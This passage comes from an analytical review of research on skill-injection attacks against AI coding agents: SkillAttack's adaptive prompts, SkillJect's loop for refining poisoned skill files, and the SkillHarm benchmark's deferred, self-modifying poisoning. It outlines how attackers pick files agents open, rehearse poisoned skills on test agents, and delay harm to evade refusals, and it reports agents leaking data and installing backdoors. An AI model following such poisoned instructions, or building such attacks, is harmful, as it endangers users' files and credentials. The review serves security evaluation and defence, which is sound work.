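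Many skills may have had fewer than 25 runs. The job-listing skill, for example, had three listed weaknesses, which allows at most 15 runs. At a 2% success rate per run, 15 runs would give about a 26% chance of at least one success, still slightly above the search's result. The 2% is also uncertain because it comes from only two successes in a hundred skills. An underlying rate of 1% or 4% could easily have produced it, and those rates would give 22% or 64% after 25 runs.

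The larger problem is the assumption that every skill is equally easy to attack. A 2% average could mean that each of the hundred skills gives way on one try in fifty. It could also mean that two skills give way every time and the other 98 never do, in which case 25 runs would achieve exactly what one run did. If $p$ is the chance of success on a particular skill, the average after 25 independent runs is

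$$1 - \mathbb{E}\left[(1 - p)^{25}\right],$$

and this can never exceed the equal-chance figure. The baseline rate of 2% is compatible with anything from 2% to 40%.

Agents' vulnerability does vary this much from task to task. For *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet with injected instructions to carry out five harmful tasks, such as running a malicious script or emailing out a user's files. The average success rate of the attacks was 57% after one attempt and 80% after 25. If every attempt at every task had a 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 attempts would almost always succeed, so some of the tasks must have been far harder than the average suggests.

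The same pattern appears in chatbot attacks, where researchers have many more attempts to work with. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) analysed repeated attacks on several models using 159 harmful requests. For any single request, the chance that every attempt had failed shrank exponentially, as the simple formula predicts. Averaged over all requests, it usually shrank much more slowly, roughly as a power of the number of attempts, because a minority of requests had a tiny chance of success on each attempt and kept the average high.

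Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this into a usable formula. They assume that the chances of success on different items follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The expected share of items that survive $N$ attempts is then

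$$\frac{\Gamma(\alpha + \beta)\,\Gamma(\beta + N)}{\Gamma(\beta)\,\Gamma(\alpha + \beta + N)},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. A small $\alpha$ means many items with almost no chance of success. As an illustration, $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 9.8$ give an average of 2% on one attempt and about 23% after 25, which is GPT-5.4's result on popular skills. Nothing in SkillAttack's data singles out those values. They only show that plain repetition could account for the whole figure under a fairly ordinary spread of difficulty, while a more extreme spread would leave most of it for the search to explain.

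Arithmetic can't settle this. Duan and colleagues could have tested it by sending the direct prompt 25 times, or by having GPT-5.4 write 25 different prompts from the audit without seeing any results. They report neither a baseline with an equal budget nor an ablation (a rerun with one component removed) to isolate the effect of the feedback.

Such baselines can be very strong. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, took 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier comparison of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training). They sent each request, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times, at a setting that made the replies highly variable. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the earlier comparison had scored 88% on the same model, and many of the others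 had scored less than 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but Chouldechova and colleagues reasonably want anyone who reports the best of many attempts to show that the new method beats resampling.

Comparing results at one attempt would not be enough either. Feng and colleagues found that one jailbreak did worse than another on a single attempt against GPT-4.1-mini but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. The success rate of blunt prompts might rise quickly with repeated attempts or hardly at all, and the direct baseline doesn't show which.

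### The jump in round three

The timing of the successes is better evidence that the search works than their total number. Duan and colleagues report the share of successful searches that first succeeded in each round. These shares and the overall success rates can be used to calculate each round's success rate among the skills that had survived the earlier rounds.

| Round | Obvious: share of successes | Contextual: share of successes | Popular: share of successes | Obvious: success among survivors | Contextual: success among survivors | Popular: success among survivors |
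|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.2% | 12.4% | 10.8% | 13% | 9% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 10.5% | 13.1% | 11.2% | 10% | 10% | 1.9% |
| 3 | 32.8% | 35.6% | 39.5% | 35% | 32% | 6.7% |
| 4 | 28.7% | 27.4% | 30.2% | 47% | 36% | 5.5% |
| 5 | 12.8% | 11.5% | 8.3% | 40% | 23% | 1.6% |

*When SkillAttack first succeeded, over all ten models. The last three columns are calculated from the published rates.*

If the attacker merely repeated prompts of the same quality, round one would have the most first successes and each later round fewer. The chance of success against a given skill would stay the same, but fewer skills would be left, and they would tend to be the harder ones. If $q$ is the chance that an attack on a given skill succeeds in any one round, the chance of a first success in round $r$, averaged over skills, is $\mathbb{E}[q(1 - q)^{r-1}]$, which cannot rise with $r$. In the Beta illustration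 above, more than a third of all successes would come in round one. On popular skills, the actual share was 10.8% in round one and 39.5% in round three. Uneven difficulty makes this pattern harder to explain by repetition.

The prompts improved after the first round, but that round was surprisingly weak. It used up to five prompts per skill, each based on an audit and worded to look harmless, and succeeded against about 1.8% of the popular skills. The direct attack, with one blunt prompt, succeeded against 2.0% on average. On the poisoned skills, the first round had lower success rates than SKILL-INJECT's ordinary tasks, with 13% against an average of 25% for obvious injections and 9% against 13% for contextual ones. The audit and the plausible wording had little effect until the attacking model had some failures to work from.

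It is less certain that the detailed feedback made the difference. The job-listing search succeeded largely by making the prompt more explicit, and an attacking model told only that its last prompt had failed might also have done that by round three. Duan and colleagues could have tested this by withholding the trajectory and changing nothing else. Feedback is still the most natural explanation for a jump of this size, and it fits the job-listing case, where the recommendation after each failure matches the next change to the prompt.

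CAISI used a cleaner design to measure the effect of tailoring on its own. Together with the UK AI Security Institute, it had human red-teamers develop attacks against Claude 3.5 Sonnet on one group of user tasks, then tested those attacks on tasks the red-teamers had not used. The success rate rose from 11% for the strongest existing attack to 81% for the strongest new one. Because the attacks were tested on new tasks, retrying the same task until something worked can't explain the increase. The attacks were hidden in data that the agent read, not in skills or prompts, so these rates don't apply to SkillAttack, but the same method of holding some tasks back could be used there.

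A single-round test would have missed the jump, whatever caused it. Only 12.8% of all SkillAttack's successes came in round one. A sixth round would probably have raised the scores for obvious injections, because about 40% of the skills that had withstood the first four rounds were successfully attacked in the fifth and final round. On popular skills, the rate had fallen back to 1.6% by round five, so more rounds of the same kind might have added little.

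### Who is attacking a poisoned skill?

The largest gains are on SKILL-INJECT's poisoned skills, and they are also the hardest to interpret. The baseline tests these skills with an honest user, while SkillAttack also lets the attacker write the user's prompt. People who plant poisoned skills normally do so because they can't give the agent orders directly. The average success rate on obvious injections rises from 25% to 84%, but part of that increase may come from revising the attack and part from giving the attacker control of the prompt.

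The baseline also looks weak compared with the original results. In Duan and colleagues' reruns in OpenClaw, Sonnet 4.5 carried out 17% of obvious injections and 20% of contextual ones, well under half the rates Schmotz and colleagues measured in Claude Code. The difference could be due to the harness, the judge or the number of test cases, all of which changed. With the original figures, the gap between the fixed attack and the adaptive one would have been much smaller.

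SKILL-INJECT had already reached similar success rates by trying several prewritten variants of each attack, without feedback. Schmotz and colleagues found that between 72% and 92% of obvious injections succeeded at least once, depending on the model. This range almost exactly matches SkillAttack's, though the user in SKILL-INJECT was honest. The two experiments used different harnesses, so they can't rank the methods. Still, a 90% success rate on obvious injections is weak evidence for adaptive search when prewritten variants can do about as well.

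### What counted as success

Duan and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the trajectory contained concrete evidence that the agent "carried out or attempted the malicious operation". This is a sensible way to measure what an agent will try to do, since an agent that tries to upload a password file is unsafe even if a firewall stops it. But it overstates the damage by an unknown amount, because the published results don't separate completed harm from attempts. A company would need that split to judge whether its permissions and network rules were adequate.

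The judge's accuracy matters more in a search than in a single test because the judge can make a mistake on every run. Suppose it wrongly reported success in 1% of harmless runs, and that these errors were independent. Over 25 runs, it would report at least one success for 22% of safe skills, which is close to GPT-5.4's whole score on popular skills. Errors at a constant rate would not produce the jump in round three, so they can't fully explain the results. But the attacking model revises its prompts using feedback about what is still missing from the attack, so the search might produce trajectories that only look harmful to the judge as well as ones that are harmful.

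Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview audited the skills, judged the outcomes and was also one of the ten targets. Its own scores as a target are unremarkable (16% on popular skills), which is mildly reassuring, but a blind spot in the model could affect both the choice of weaknesses and the verdicts. GPT-5.4 was both attacker and target, and its 23% on popular skills is nearly double the figure for GPT-5.4-nano. This may be because a model is good at writing prompts that work on itself, or because the larger model is better at completing the steps of an attack. Duan and colleagues acknowledge the single judge as a limitation and suggest adding other judges or human annotators. Having people check a sample of the 164 successes on popular skills would be an easy first step.

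### When the user is the attacker

SkillAttack assumes a hostile user, which makes little sense on a personal laptop, where the person prompting the agent usually owns the machine. OpenClaw's developers intend it for this kind of personal use. Its *Security trust model* documentation page says they support a single operator, or a team whose members trust each other, for each gateway (the process that connects agents to their users). Everyone who can message an agent with tools shares that agent's authority. The developers count prompt injection as a vulnerability only if it also gets around an access policy, a login or a sandbox. They would presumably reject many of SkillAttack's findings on those grounds.

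That is a coherent position, but people don't always deploy software the way its developers intend. OpenClaw's security guide warns about a shared Slack workspace where everyone can message the same bot. Anyone there can steer the bot's tools and could potentially get it to send out any sensitive files or credentials it holds. By default, an agent that runs outside a sandbox can also read the sessions of every other agent on the gateway, including other users' transcripts. The guide accepts an agent shared by a company team, as long as the members trust each other and the agent handles only business matters. The attacker in that case would have to be a disloyal colleague or someone who had taken over a colleague's account.

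Hostile prompts are a more obvious concern when an organisation offers an agent to strangers, as with the document assistant, and a stranger can try again after a refusal. The operator may be able to limit the number of attempts or notice a customer who keeps rewording the same odd request. SkillAttack's targets did not have these defences.

Even in these settings, it isn't clear how much the skill contributes. By default, OpenClaw lets a trusted operator's agent run commands on the host without asking for approval, so anyone who can message the agent could ask it to read a file or run a program, whether or not any installed skill has a flaw. The direct attack's results suggest that blunt requests seldom work, but Duan and colleagues did not try SkillAttack's refined prompts on an agent without the skill. If the prompts worked as often without it, repairing the skill would achieve little,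 and the owner would need to restrict the agent's access. A flaw in a skill should matter most when the owner has already limited the agent to a few tools and one of the skill's scripts can do something those tools can't.

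## Refining poisoned skills against a test agent

In SkillAttack, the attacker could keep sending the agent new prompts. Someone who publishes a poisoned skill can't intervene after a user installs it, but can test it beforehand. SkillJect, which Jia and colleagues released in February 2026 and expanded in June, automates this by trying versions of a skill on a test agent and rewriting the ones that fail.

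### Three agents in a loop

The search begins with a legitimate skill and a harmful script prepared in advance. SkillJect adds the script to the skill's folder, and three agents then take turns. An attacking agent rewrites SKILL.md so that the skill's instructions call for the script. A test agent receives the modified skill and carries out an ordinary task for an honest user. An evaluating agent reads the trajectory, reports whether the script ran and, if it didn't, gives a reason. In outline:

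```
add the prepared script to the skill's folder
write a first version of SKILL.md
repeat until the revisions run out:
    run the test agent on one or more ordinary tasks
    record how often the script ran, and why it did not
    keep this version if it is the best so far
    stop if the script ran on every task
    rewrite SKILL.md using the record of earlier rounds
return the best version
```

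Only SKILL.md changes between rounds. The script stays the same, and so does the user's task in the main experiments, because each skill has only one task. Any improvement therefore comes from the rewritten instructions or from chance.

As with hostile prompts, the reason a poisoned skill fails determines what to change next. A revision that overcomes a refusal may not help if the agent ignored the script, and it could make the attack less effective.

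A pass-or-fail verdict on a weak attack gives the attacker little information. Information is usually measured by entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability of each possible verdict. The crudest attack in the February experiments succeeded 5% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a pass-or-fail verdict carries only about 0.29 bits, because the attacker can nearly always guess it beforehand. If the failures were half refusals and half cases where the agent ignored the script, telling them apart would add 0.95 bits.

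### The February and June results

Both versions of the study cover four types of harm: leaking information, gaining extra privileges, writing files without authorization and installing a backdoor. In the February version, Jia and colleagues used 50 tasks, with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the attacking agent to represent an attacker on a small budget. For the June version, they collected 100 real skills, wrote one task for each, and tested two harnesses, one of them Claude Code. They tested each skill for all four types of harm, which made 400 cases per model. The attacking agent could revise each skill up to five times.

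The February baseline, "direct injection", pastes the harmful commands straight into SKILL.md, with no separate script and no second try.

| Test agent's model | February: direct injection | February: SkillJect | June: SkillJect | June: skills refined on GLM-4.7 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 10.0% | 98.5% | 97.2% | – |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 10.0% | 96.0% | 94.6% | 79.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 18.5% | 88.5% | 83.8% | 49.8% |
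| Claude Sonnet (4.5 in February, 4.6 in June) | 5.0% | 97.5% | 52.8% | 35.8% |

*Attack success rates in the two versions of SkillJect. The June SkillJect column gives the rates in Claude Code after five revisions.*

SkillJect's average success rate over the four models fell from 95.1% in February to 82.1% in June, mostly because the rate for Sonnet dropped by almost 45 points after Jia and colleagues replaced Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6. They also changed the tasks, but the rates for the other three models moved by less than 5 points, so the newer Claude model is the most likely cause. The February version had called Sonnet 4.5 a "safety paradox" because it resisted direct injection best yet gave way to SkillJect almost every time. That version suggested that training a model to reject openly bad commands might leave it more trusting of documented procedures. The June results weaken that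 explanation, since Sonnet 4.6 was by far the most resistant of the four models to SkillJect.

The definition of success changed as well. In February, an attack counted only if the script ran and caused the intended harm, such as a file arriving at the researchers' listening server, whereas in June the script only had to run. The looser test should, if anything, have raised the June figures, so it can't explain the drop. But the June figures are weaker evidence of damage. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the consequences of running the script would depend on the sandbox, file permissions, network access and whether a user has to approve commands.

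Direct injection is also a weak baseline. SKILL-INJECT had already shown that agents are more likely to carry out a harmful action when it is moved from SKILL.md into a script, so part of SkillJect's lead comes from using a script. The June version includes a fairer comparison, in which another attack used the same skills and harmful scripts. SkillJect still did better, succeeding 48.9% of the time on Sonnet 4.6, compared with 26.7% for the other attack. That gain is useful but much smaller than the increase from 5% to 97.5%.

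### How much the feedback contributes

Jia and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time, using GLM-4.7 as the test agent's model. The full method succeeded in 97.2% of cases. The rate fell to 91.0% without a preliminary step in which the attacking agent analyses the script, to 78.8% without a rule about how the attacking agent should rewrite the skill, and to 80.5% without the feedback loop.

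The last figure means that the attacking agent's first version of the poisoned skill already worked in 322 of the 400 cases, compared with 389 for the full method. Most of SkillJect's advantage on this model therefore came before the attacking agent had seen any runs. Feedback looked more important in the February version of the paper, where stopping the search after one round cut the success rate from 98% to 56%, but that test covered only information leaks on MiniMax-M2.1.

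Turning off the loop removes the feedback and also cuts the number of attempts from as many as six to one. If every case had an 80.5% chance of success on each try, a second try without feedback would raise the success rate to about 96%. The cases that failed the first time are probably harder than average, so retrying without feedback would do somewhat worse than that. Still, the loop only had to turn about 67 of the 78 initial failures into successes over five revisions, or roughly a third of the remaining failures per round. An attacking agent that wrote six versions without feedback might do as well.

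A cumulative success rate can't fall over successive rounds, even if later attempts are no better than the first. Its steady rise therefore doesn't by itself show that feedback guides the rewriting, though the June version presents it as a sign of this. SkillAttack's data provided stronger evidence, because success jumped in the third round and repetition couldn't easily produce that. By contrast, Jia and colleagues describe larger gains early on and smaller ones later for most models, which independent attempts would also produce.

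These ablations don't show how much diagnosing refused or ignored runs helps. Measuring that would require a run with the same number of revisions in which the attacking agent learns only that the last version failed. Diagnosis is still a sensible idea, and it may matter more on models like Sonnet 4.6, where many first attempts fail.

### Does the skill only fool the test agent?

The main objection to this kind of search is that it may overfit to the test agent. An attacking agent that rewrites a skill until the test agent runs the script may have found only a quirk of that agent. The victim may use another model, a different harness or stricter instructions, and will have other tasks.

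Jia and colleagues tested the change of model by taking the skills refined on GLM-4.7 and running them unaltered on the other three models. The last column of the table gives the results. They describe the fall from 97.2% on GLM-4.7 to 35.8% on Sonnet 4.6 as a loss of 61.4 points, but most of that isn't overfitting. Sonnet 4.6 is simply harder to attack, and a search run directly on it reached only 52.8%. The loss splits into two parts:

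$$97.2 - 35.8 = \underbrace{(97.2 - 52.8)}_{\text{harder target: } 44.4} + \underbrace{(52.8 - 35.8)}_{\text{wrong test agent: } 17.0}$$

For GPT-5-mini, the same sum gives 13.4 points for the harder target and 34.0 for the wrong test agent. For MiniMax-M2.1, it gives 2.6 and 14.8. So rehearsing on the wrong model cost the attacker somewhere between 15 and 34 points. That is a real cost, but skills that still work on a third or more of the cases, on a model the attacker never tried, are a long way from quirks of GLM-4.7. (The February version tested only backdoors and found transfer rates of 60% to 88%.)

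The results look worse for the search when the task changes. For each skill, Jia and colleagues had a language model write 20 more tasks, then ran the refined skill on them without changing it. On GLM-4.7, success fell from 98% to 80% for backdoors, from 98% to 72% for leaks, from 95% to 77% for extra privileges and from 98% to 70% for unauthorized writes. The average of about 75% is a better estimate of what a publisher could expect from that model than the headline 97%, because the higher figure was measured on the same tasks used in the search.

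In SkillJect's algorithm, the attacking agent writes its first version from the skill and the script, without seeing the user's task. The 80.5% for first versions is therefore already a result on an unseen task, and it is higher than the 75% for refined skills on new tasks. Taken at face value, this means refinement helped only with the task used to refine the skill. However, the new tasks may have been harder, or less likely to lead the agent to the script (the original ones explicitly ask the agent to use the skill). Running the unrefined skills on the same 20 tasks would settle whether refinement produces a generally better poisoned skill, which remains unproven.

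Part of the problem is that the search uses one task per skill and stops after a single successful run, even if the same version would fail on the next request. The algorithm allows for a batch of tasks in each round, which would favour versions that work on a wider range of requests but would also multiply the number of agent runs.

A victim's agent may also have instructions that the test agent lacked. Jia and colleagues wrapped each task in a directive to read every script before running it and to refuse harmful ones. On GLM-4.7, this cut the average attack success rate from 97.3% to 48.3%. The rate fell to 10% for leaks but only to 77% for unauthorized writes. *Defenses & Enablers For Skill Injection Attacks on Terminal Based Agents* (2026) reports a similar experiment with a fixed set of 139 cases drawn from SKILL-INJECT. A general security policy in the system prompt lowered the attack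 success rate for Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code from 36.0% to 26.6%, and a more targeted policy lowered it to 23.0%, with no loss of completed tasks.

Such directives are easy to add and evidently worth having. But an attacker who expects one can add it to the test agent and search again. The description of SkillJect's defence test doesn't make clear whether the attacking agent could revise its skills with the directive in place. If it couldn't, 48.3% is the result for an attacker who hadn't prepared for the directive.

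### Rehearsing without the victim

A real publisher cannot watch the victim's runs, but SkillJect doesn't require seeing them. Anyone can download a popular harness, pay for access to the model behind it and run the search on their own computer. The publisher is at a disadvantage mainly against private agents with unusual models, tools or instructions.

An attacker who publishes a skill can learn that it worked if its script sends data out. If no data arrives, the attacker can't tell whether the agent refused, the agent ignored the script, or nobody used the skill. SkillJect's evaluating agent distinguishes these cases in tests before publication.

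In *One Skill, Two Masters*, Hao, Min and colleagues (2026) adapted SkillJect to work without feedback from the real tasks, though it could use simulated runs of the original skill and repair one formatting error. They tested it on Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5, using 25 tasks across 17 skills and five types of harm, and counted a success if the harm occurred in either of two runs. The adapted SkillJect succeeded 12.9% of the time, compared with 44.7% for a simpler attack modelled on SKILL-INJECT's scripts.

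That is a poor result for a method that scored above 90% on several models. Against a wary model, the method's success may depend mostly on the feedback, contrary to what the GLM-4.7 ablation suggests. Or the style of attack may have aged, and Sonnet 5.5 would also have resisted the full method. The agent voiced suspicion in 56% of the runs with SkillJect's skills. Hao and colleagues didn't run the complete loop against Sonnet 5.5, so their comparison can't separate the two explanations and shouldn't count as a failed replication of SkillJect.

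The same experiment weakens the claim that a publisher needs to test a skill on the victim's own model. Hao and colleagues' method, PERSIST, reached 71.8% on Sonnet 5.5 with skills built entirely from simulated tasks. They also ran a fixed set of these skills on four other combinations of harness and model, and the harm occurred in 69% to 96% of cases. The highest rates were on a DeepSeek model in the same harness that had run the simulations. This could reflect some overfitting, or that agent may be more susceptible than the others.

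Overfitting is much less of a worry for developers testing their own agent. They have the exact model, harness and instructions, and they want to know what could get past that setup, so a poisoned skill that works only on their agent is still relevant. They only need to avoid reporting the result as a rate for agents in general.

### One package, many tasks

SkillAttack and SkillJect both put a target agent in the loop, but they search for different things. Write $\tau(x, s)$ for the trajectory when a user makes request $x$ with skill $s$ installed. SkillAttack needs only one prompt that leads to $J(\tau(x, s)) = 1$. A publisher has to choose a single modified skill $s'$ before anyone makes a request, and wants

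$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{T}}\left[\Pr[J(\tau(x, s')) = 1]\right]$$

to be as high as possible, where $\mathcal{T}$ is the range of tasks that users will actually bring. Prompt search succeeds when it finds one weak spot. A package succeeds to the extent that it works on average. SkillAttack's best result on popular skills (26%) and SkillJect's 75% on new tasks are therefore not two scores on one scale, quite apart from the fact that SkillJect's attacker got to rewrite the skill.

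SkillJect also assumes that the agent has already chosen the poisoned skill. In real use, the agent may have to choose from dozens of skills, so the overall success rate is the chance that it picks the poisoned one multiplied by the chance that the attack then works. *Surviving the Router* (2026) tests both steps, with one poisoned skill serving a whole cluster of related tasks. A method designed to get the skill selected as well as obeyed beat SkillJect on both measures, including in a harder test with 780 similar skills added as distractors. SkillJect wasn't designed to get skills selected, and Jia and colleagues list the assumption that the skill has already been chosen among their limitations.

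Repeated use helps the publisher, because the attack may need to work only once. Hao and colleagues make this point when explaining why they count success over two runs. If a skill had a 36% chance of causing harm on each use, roughly the transfer rate to Sonnet 4.6, the chance of harm at least once in five independent uses would be about 89%. Real uses aren't independent, because some users will only give the agent tasks on which the attack fails.

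A refusal matters little during the search, because the attacking agent can write another version of the script. After the skill is published, a user whose agent refuses the script and explains why may delete the skill and report it to the registry, which could then remove it for everyone. SkillJect's score counts a refusal as no worse for the attacker than an ignored script, but someone publishing a poisoned skill would much rather have the script ignored.

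## Building attack sets without feedback from the target

SkillJect has to run the agent again for every revision, and the skills it produces work better on the test agent than on others. A red team that wants hundreds of attacks on dozens of skills could instead have a coding agent write each attack from the skill, without seeing how a target responds. *SkillHarm*, a benchmark that Ning, Zhang and colleagues released in June 2026, takes this approach. Its pipeline, AutoSkillHarm, produced 879 attack samples across 71 skills.

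As with SkillJect, the assumed attacker is a publisher who can't see the victim's tasks or runs, so the attack has to work during ordinary use of the skill.

### Choosing files that agents open

An attack in a file that agents never open says little about how they would handle it. AutoSkillHarm avoids wasting samples this way by starting from records of ordinary work. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, had agents attempt tasks with and without harmless skills, and published the trajectories. For each task $T$ and skill file $f$, Ning and colleagues calculated

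$$r_{T,f} = \frac{n_{T,f}}{N_T},$$

where $N_T$ is the number of recorded runs of the task and $n_{T,f}$ the number in which the agent used the file. They kept files with a rate of at least 30%, up to three documents and three scripts per task. In the PDF skill, for example, agents summarising a document would nearly always open SKILL.md and almost never the guide to forms, so the pipeline would poison SKILL.md.

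This left 142 places for an attack, 106 in documents and 36 in scripts. The researchers dropped 23 tasks, either because no file reached the threshold or because agents used the files too unevenly. The results therefore describe well-placed attacks. A publisher could also place attacks well by watching an agent use the clean skill a few times. Some agents in the later tests still often didn't open files that had reached the threshold.

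The tasks come from several fields, including science, finance and office work, but all suit an agent that works on code, data and documents through a command line. The results may not apply to skills for booking travel or answering customers.

### Designing the attacks and discarding the bad ones

Claude Code with Opus 4.7 designed the attacks. For each chosen file and type of harm, it picked a specific harmful end state, edited the skill to produce it, and wrote a deterministic evaluator to check for it. If the harm was theft of a login key, for example, Claude Code also put a fake key in the test container. The evaluator had to report failure when run before the attack, and it ignored how the attack reached the end state and whether the agent finished the user's task. Claude Code's instructions ruled out attacks that relied on the exact prompt or on file names specific to one task.

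The benchmark sorts its 12 types of harm into three groups. Harms to the *data pipeline* are leaking data, falsifying the output, and contaminating trusted data. Harms to the *system environment* are weakening access controls, changing files outside the task, installing a backdoor, disrupting a service, installing malware, and corrupting system settings. Harms to the *agent's autonomy* are diverting it from the user's task, having it delete evidence of earlier malicious activity, and using its authority to send the attacker's messages to other people.

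The last stage removed invalid candidates. The researchers ran every candidate on Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and on Codex with GPT-5.4. A separate reviewing agent, also using Opus 4.7, then examined the trajectories to check that the harm was possible, the evaluator measured it correctly and the attack was well made. It kept 70% of the candidates. The designer never saw these runs, so it couldn't use them to improve an attack.

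To check the reviewer, a human annotator judged 20 kept and 20 discarded candidates and agreed with 87.5% of the decisions. Four of the five disagreements were about discarded candidates. The fifth was about how plausible a kept attack was, so the annotator found no kept sample with an impossible goal or a faulty evaluator. This suggests the samples are valid, though 20 kept candidates are few for a set of 879.

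However, the filter probably raises the success rates. Broken containers and similar faults account for 32% of the discards, and it was clearly right to remove those. But 47% of the discards had a weak cover story, and the reviewer was shown two agents' responses when it was supposed to judge whether an attack was framed "compellingly enough to be followed". It would have been likely to remove attacks that both agents had recognized as attacks.

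A side experiment by Ning and colleagues gives some idea of how much the filter raises success rates. They had Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 each design attacks for the same targets to find out how much the designer matters. Opus's attacks that cause harm straight away succeeded 61.8% of the time against GPT-5.4 in Codex, compared with 86.3% in the benchmark itself. Against Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, the rates were 33.2% and 52.4%. The side experiment's rates were probably lower because it left out the filter. If the 30% of candidates that the filter removes nearly all fail, including them would lower 86.3% to about 60% and 52.4% to about 37%, close to the side experiment's results.

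A competent attacker would also discard failed attacks, so the higher figures are still a fair guide to what a diligent publisher could achieve. But the target's behavior does affect the set. AutoSkillHarm writes each attack without feedback, then uses runs by two of the agents it scores to help decide which attacks to keep.

Attacks that cause harm straight away had an average success rate of 47.5% with both designers. Against Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, the benchmark's attacks of this kind succeeded 52.4% of the time, almost the same as the 52.8% that SkillJect reached after five revisions. The match is partly luck, because the two studies used different skills, harms and tests of success, but it suggests that a capable designer can manage without a revision loop.

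### Harm in a later session

In 687 of the samples, which Ning and colleagues call "fixed-payload poisoning", the harm occurs in the same session as the task that triggers it. In the other 192, which they call "self-mutating poisoning", the harm is deferred until a later task reuses the skill.

Suppose a user installs a poisoned PDF skill and on Monday asks the agent to extract some text. The agent does so, nothing is stolen and the run looks fine, but one of the skill's scripts changes another file in the skill's folder. On Thursday, the user makes another harmless request, asking the agent to fill in a form. The agent loads the changed file, follows it and leaks the form.

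Write $s_0$ for the skill as installed and $s_1$ for the skill after Monday's task. If $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the two requests, the attack is designed so that

$$J(\tau(x_A, s_0)) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad J(\tau(x_B, s_1)) = 1.$$

SkillHarm copies the skill's folder from the first task's container into the second's, and runs the evaluator after the second task. An ordinary test gives each task a fresh container with $s_0$ in it and discards the container afterwards. Someone could test every task that way and find nothing, because the changed file wouldn't exist when the agent loaded the skill for the form-filling task.

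A tester could still catch this kind of attack within one session by comparing the skill's folder before and after the run, since extracting text from a PDF shouldn't change the skill's files. Making the folder read-only should also block the attack. The researchers tried neither method, though both might take less effort than the defences they did try.

The evidence on deferred harm comes from 192 samples, but these cover only 12 pairs of tasks and six skills, and all of them use the same persistence mechanism, a script that changes other files in the skill. Three coding agents proposed the pairs and scored them for feasibility and the severity of the possible harm, so the pairs are deliberately favourable to an attacker. The quality of the designer also matters more for deferred attacks. In the side experiment, Opus's deferred attacks did better than GPT-5.4's by 10.6 points against Codex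 and 15.1 against Claude Code.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Plant, Persist, Trigger*, found that deferred harm can occur without a dishonest skill author. They put harmful instructions in material that an agent reads during one request, such as the output of a tool. The agent could then save the instructions in its memory or in a reusable skill, or carry them forward in the conversation. A later, harmless request gave them a chance to take effect. Most of the tests used simulated tools, and fixed rules checked whether the agent had taken the harmful actions.

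Across seven models, planted instructions succeeded 8.8% of the time when the harm had to occur within a single request and 39.2% of the time when the agent had saved them in a skill. The rate rose from 6.2% to 92.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro but fell from 3.1% to zero for Llama 3.3 70B. The two conditions differ in more than delay. An agent may distrust a command in a tool's output but follow the same command in a skill, so the skill's added authority could explain much of the increase.

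The delay seemed to make refusals rarer in SkillHarm. Sonnet 4.6 refused 25.3% of the attacks that caused harm immediately but only 2.1% of the deferred ones. Ning and colleagues think that separating the preparation from the harm hides the attacker's intent. That is plausible, but every deferred attack also begins in a script, and scripts worked much better against Sonnet even when the harm was immediate. Immediate attacks succeeded 88.0% of the time in scripts and 46.9% in documents. A fair test of the delay would compare deferred attacks with immediate ones that also start in scripts.

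### Failed attacks and unopened files

For the conditional ASR, GPT-5.4 labeled each trajectory by whether the agent had engaged with the poisoned file, meaning it had read or run it. It also labeled whether the agent had explicitly refused. On 50 trajectories, its labels matched a human's 97% of the time for engagement and 99% of the time for refusal.

| Harness | Model | Immediate: ASR | Deferred: ASR | Immediate: conditional ASR | Deferred: conditional ASR | Immediate: refused | Deferred: refused |
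|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4% | 51.6% | 62.6% | 70.2% | 25.3% | 2.1% |
| Claude Code | Opus 4.7 | 27.4% | 9.4% | 41.3% | 41.5% | 37.8% | 14.1% |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 86.3% | 69.3% | 90.7% | 77.4% | 2.8% | 1.0% |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 81.4% | 65.6% | 85.6% | 72.7% | 4.6% | 3.1% |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 3 Flash | 63.8% | 45.8% | 81.7% | 61.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| OpenCode | Qwen 3.6 27B | 53.9% | 51.6% | 68.4% | 65.0% | 5.8% | 0.0% |
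| OpenCode | Opus 4.7 | 35.1% | 39.5% | 40.5% | 53.2% | 57.4% | 19.5% |
| OpenCode | GPT-5.4 | 76.1% | 50.0% | 85.6% | 67.2% | 4.3% | 1.0% |

*Results on SkillHarm for eight combinations of harness and model, with one run per sample.*

The most striking figure is the 9.4% for deferred attacks on Opus 4.7 in Claude Code. Taken alone, it suggests an agent that resists more than nine attacks in ten. But if an attack can succeed only when the agent engages with the poisoned file, then

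$$\text{ASR} = \Pr[\text{engaged}] \times \text{conditional ASR},$$

and the agent engaged in about $9.4 / 41.5 \approx 23\%$ of the runs. In the other 77%, it never got as far as the file that was supposed to cause the harm.

The assumption is nearly right. If the percentages cover all 192 runs, 18 runs ended in harm, and a conditional ASR of 41.5% fits only 17 successful attacks in 41 runs with engagement. The engagement rate is then 21%, and one attack succeeded in a run that GPT-5.4 classified as having no engagement. Opus 4.7 therefore never engaged with the file in about 151 runs, but it explicitly refused in only 27. Most of its apparent safety on deferred attacks came from doing the work another way, such as writing its own code instead of using the skill's.

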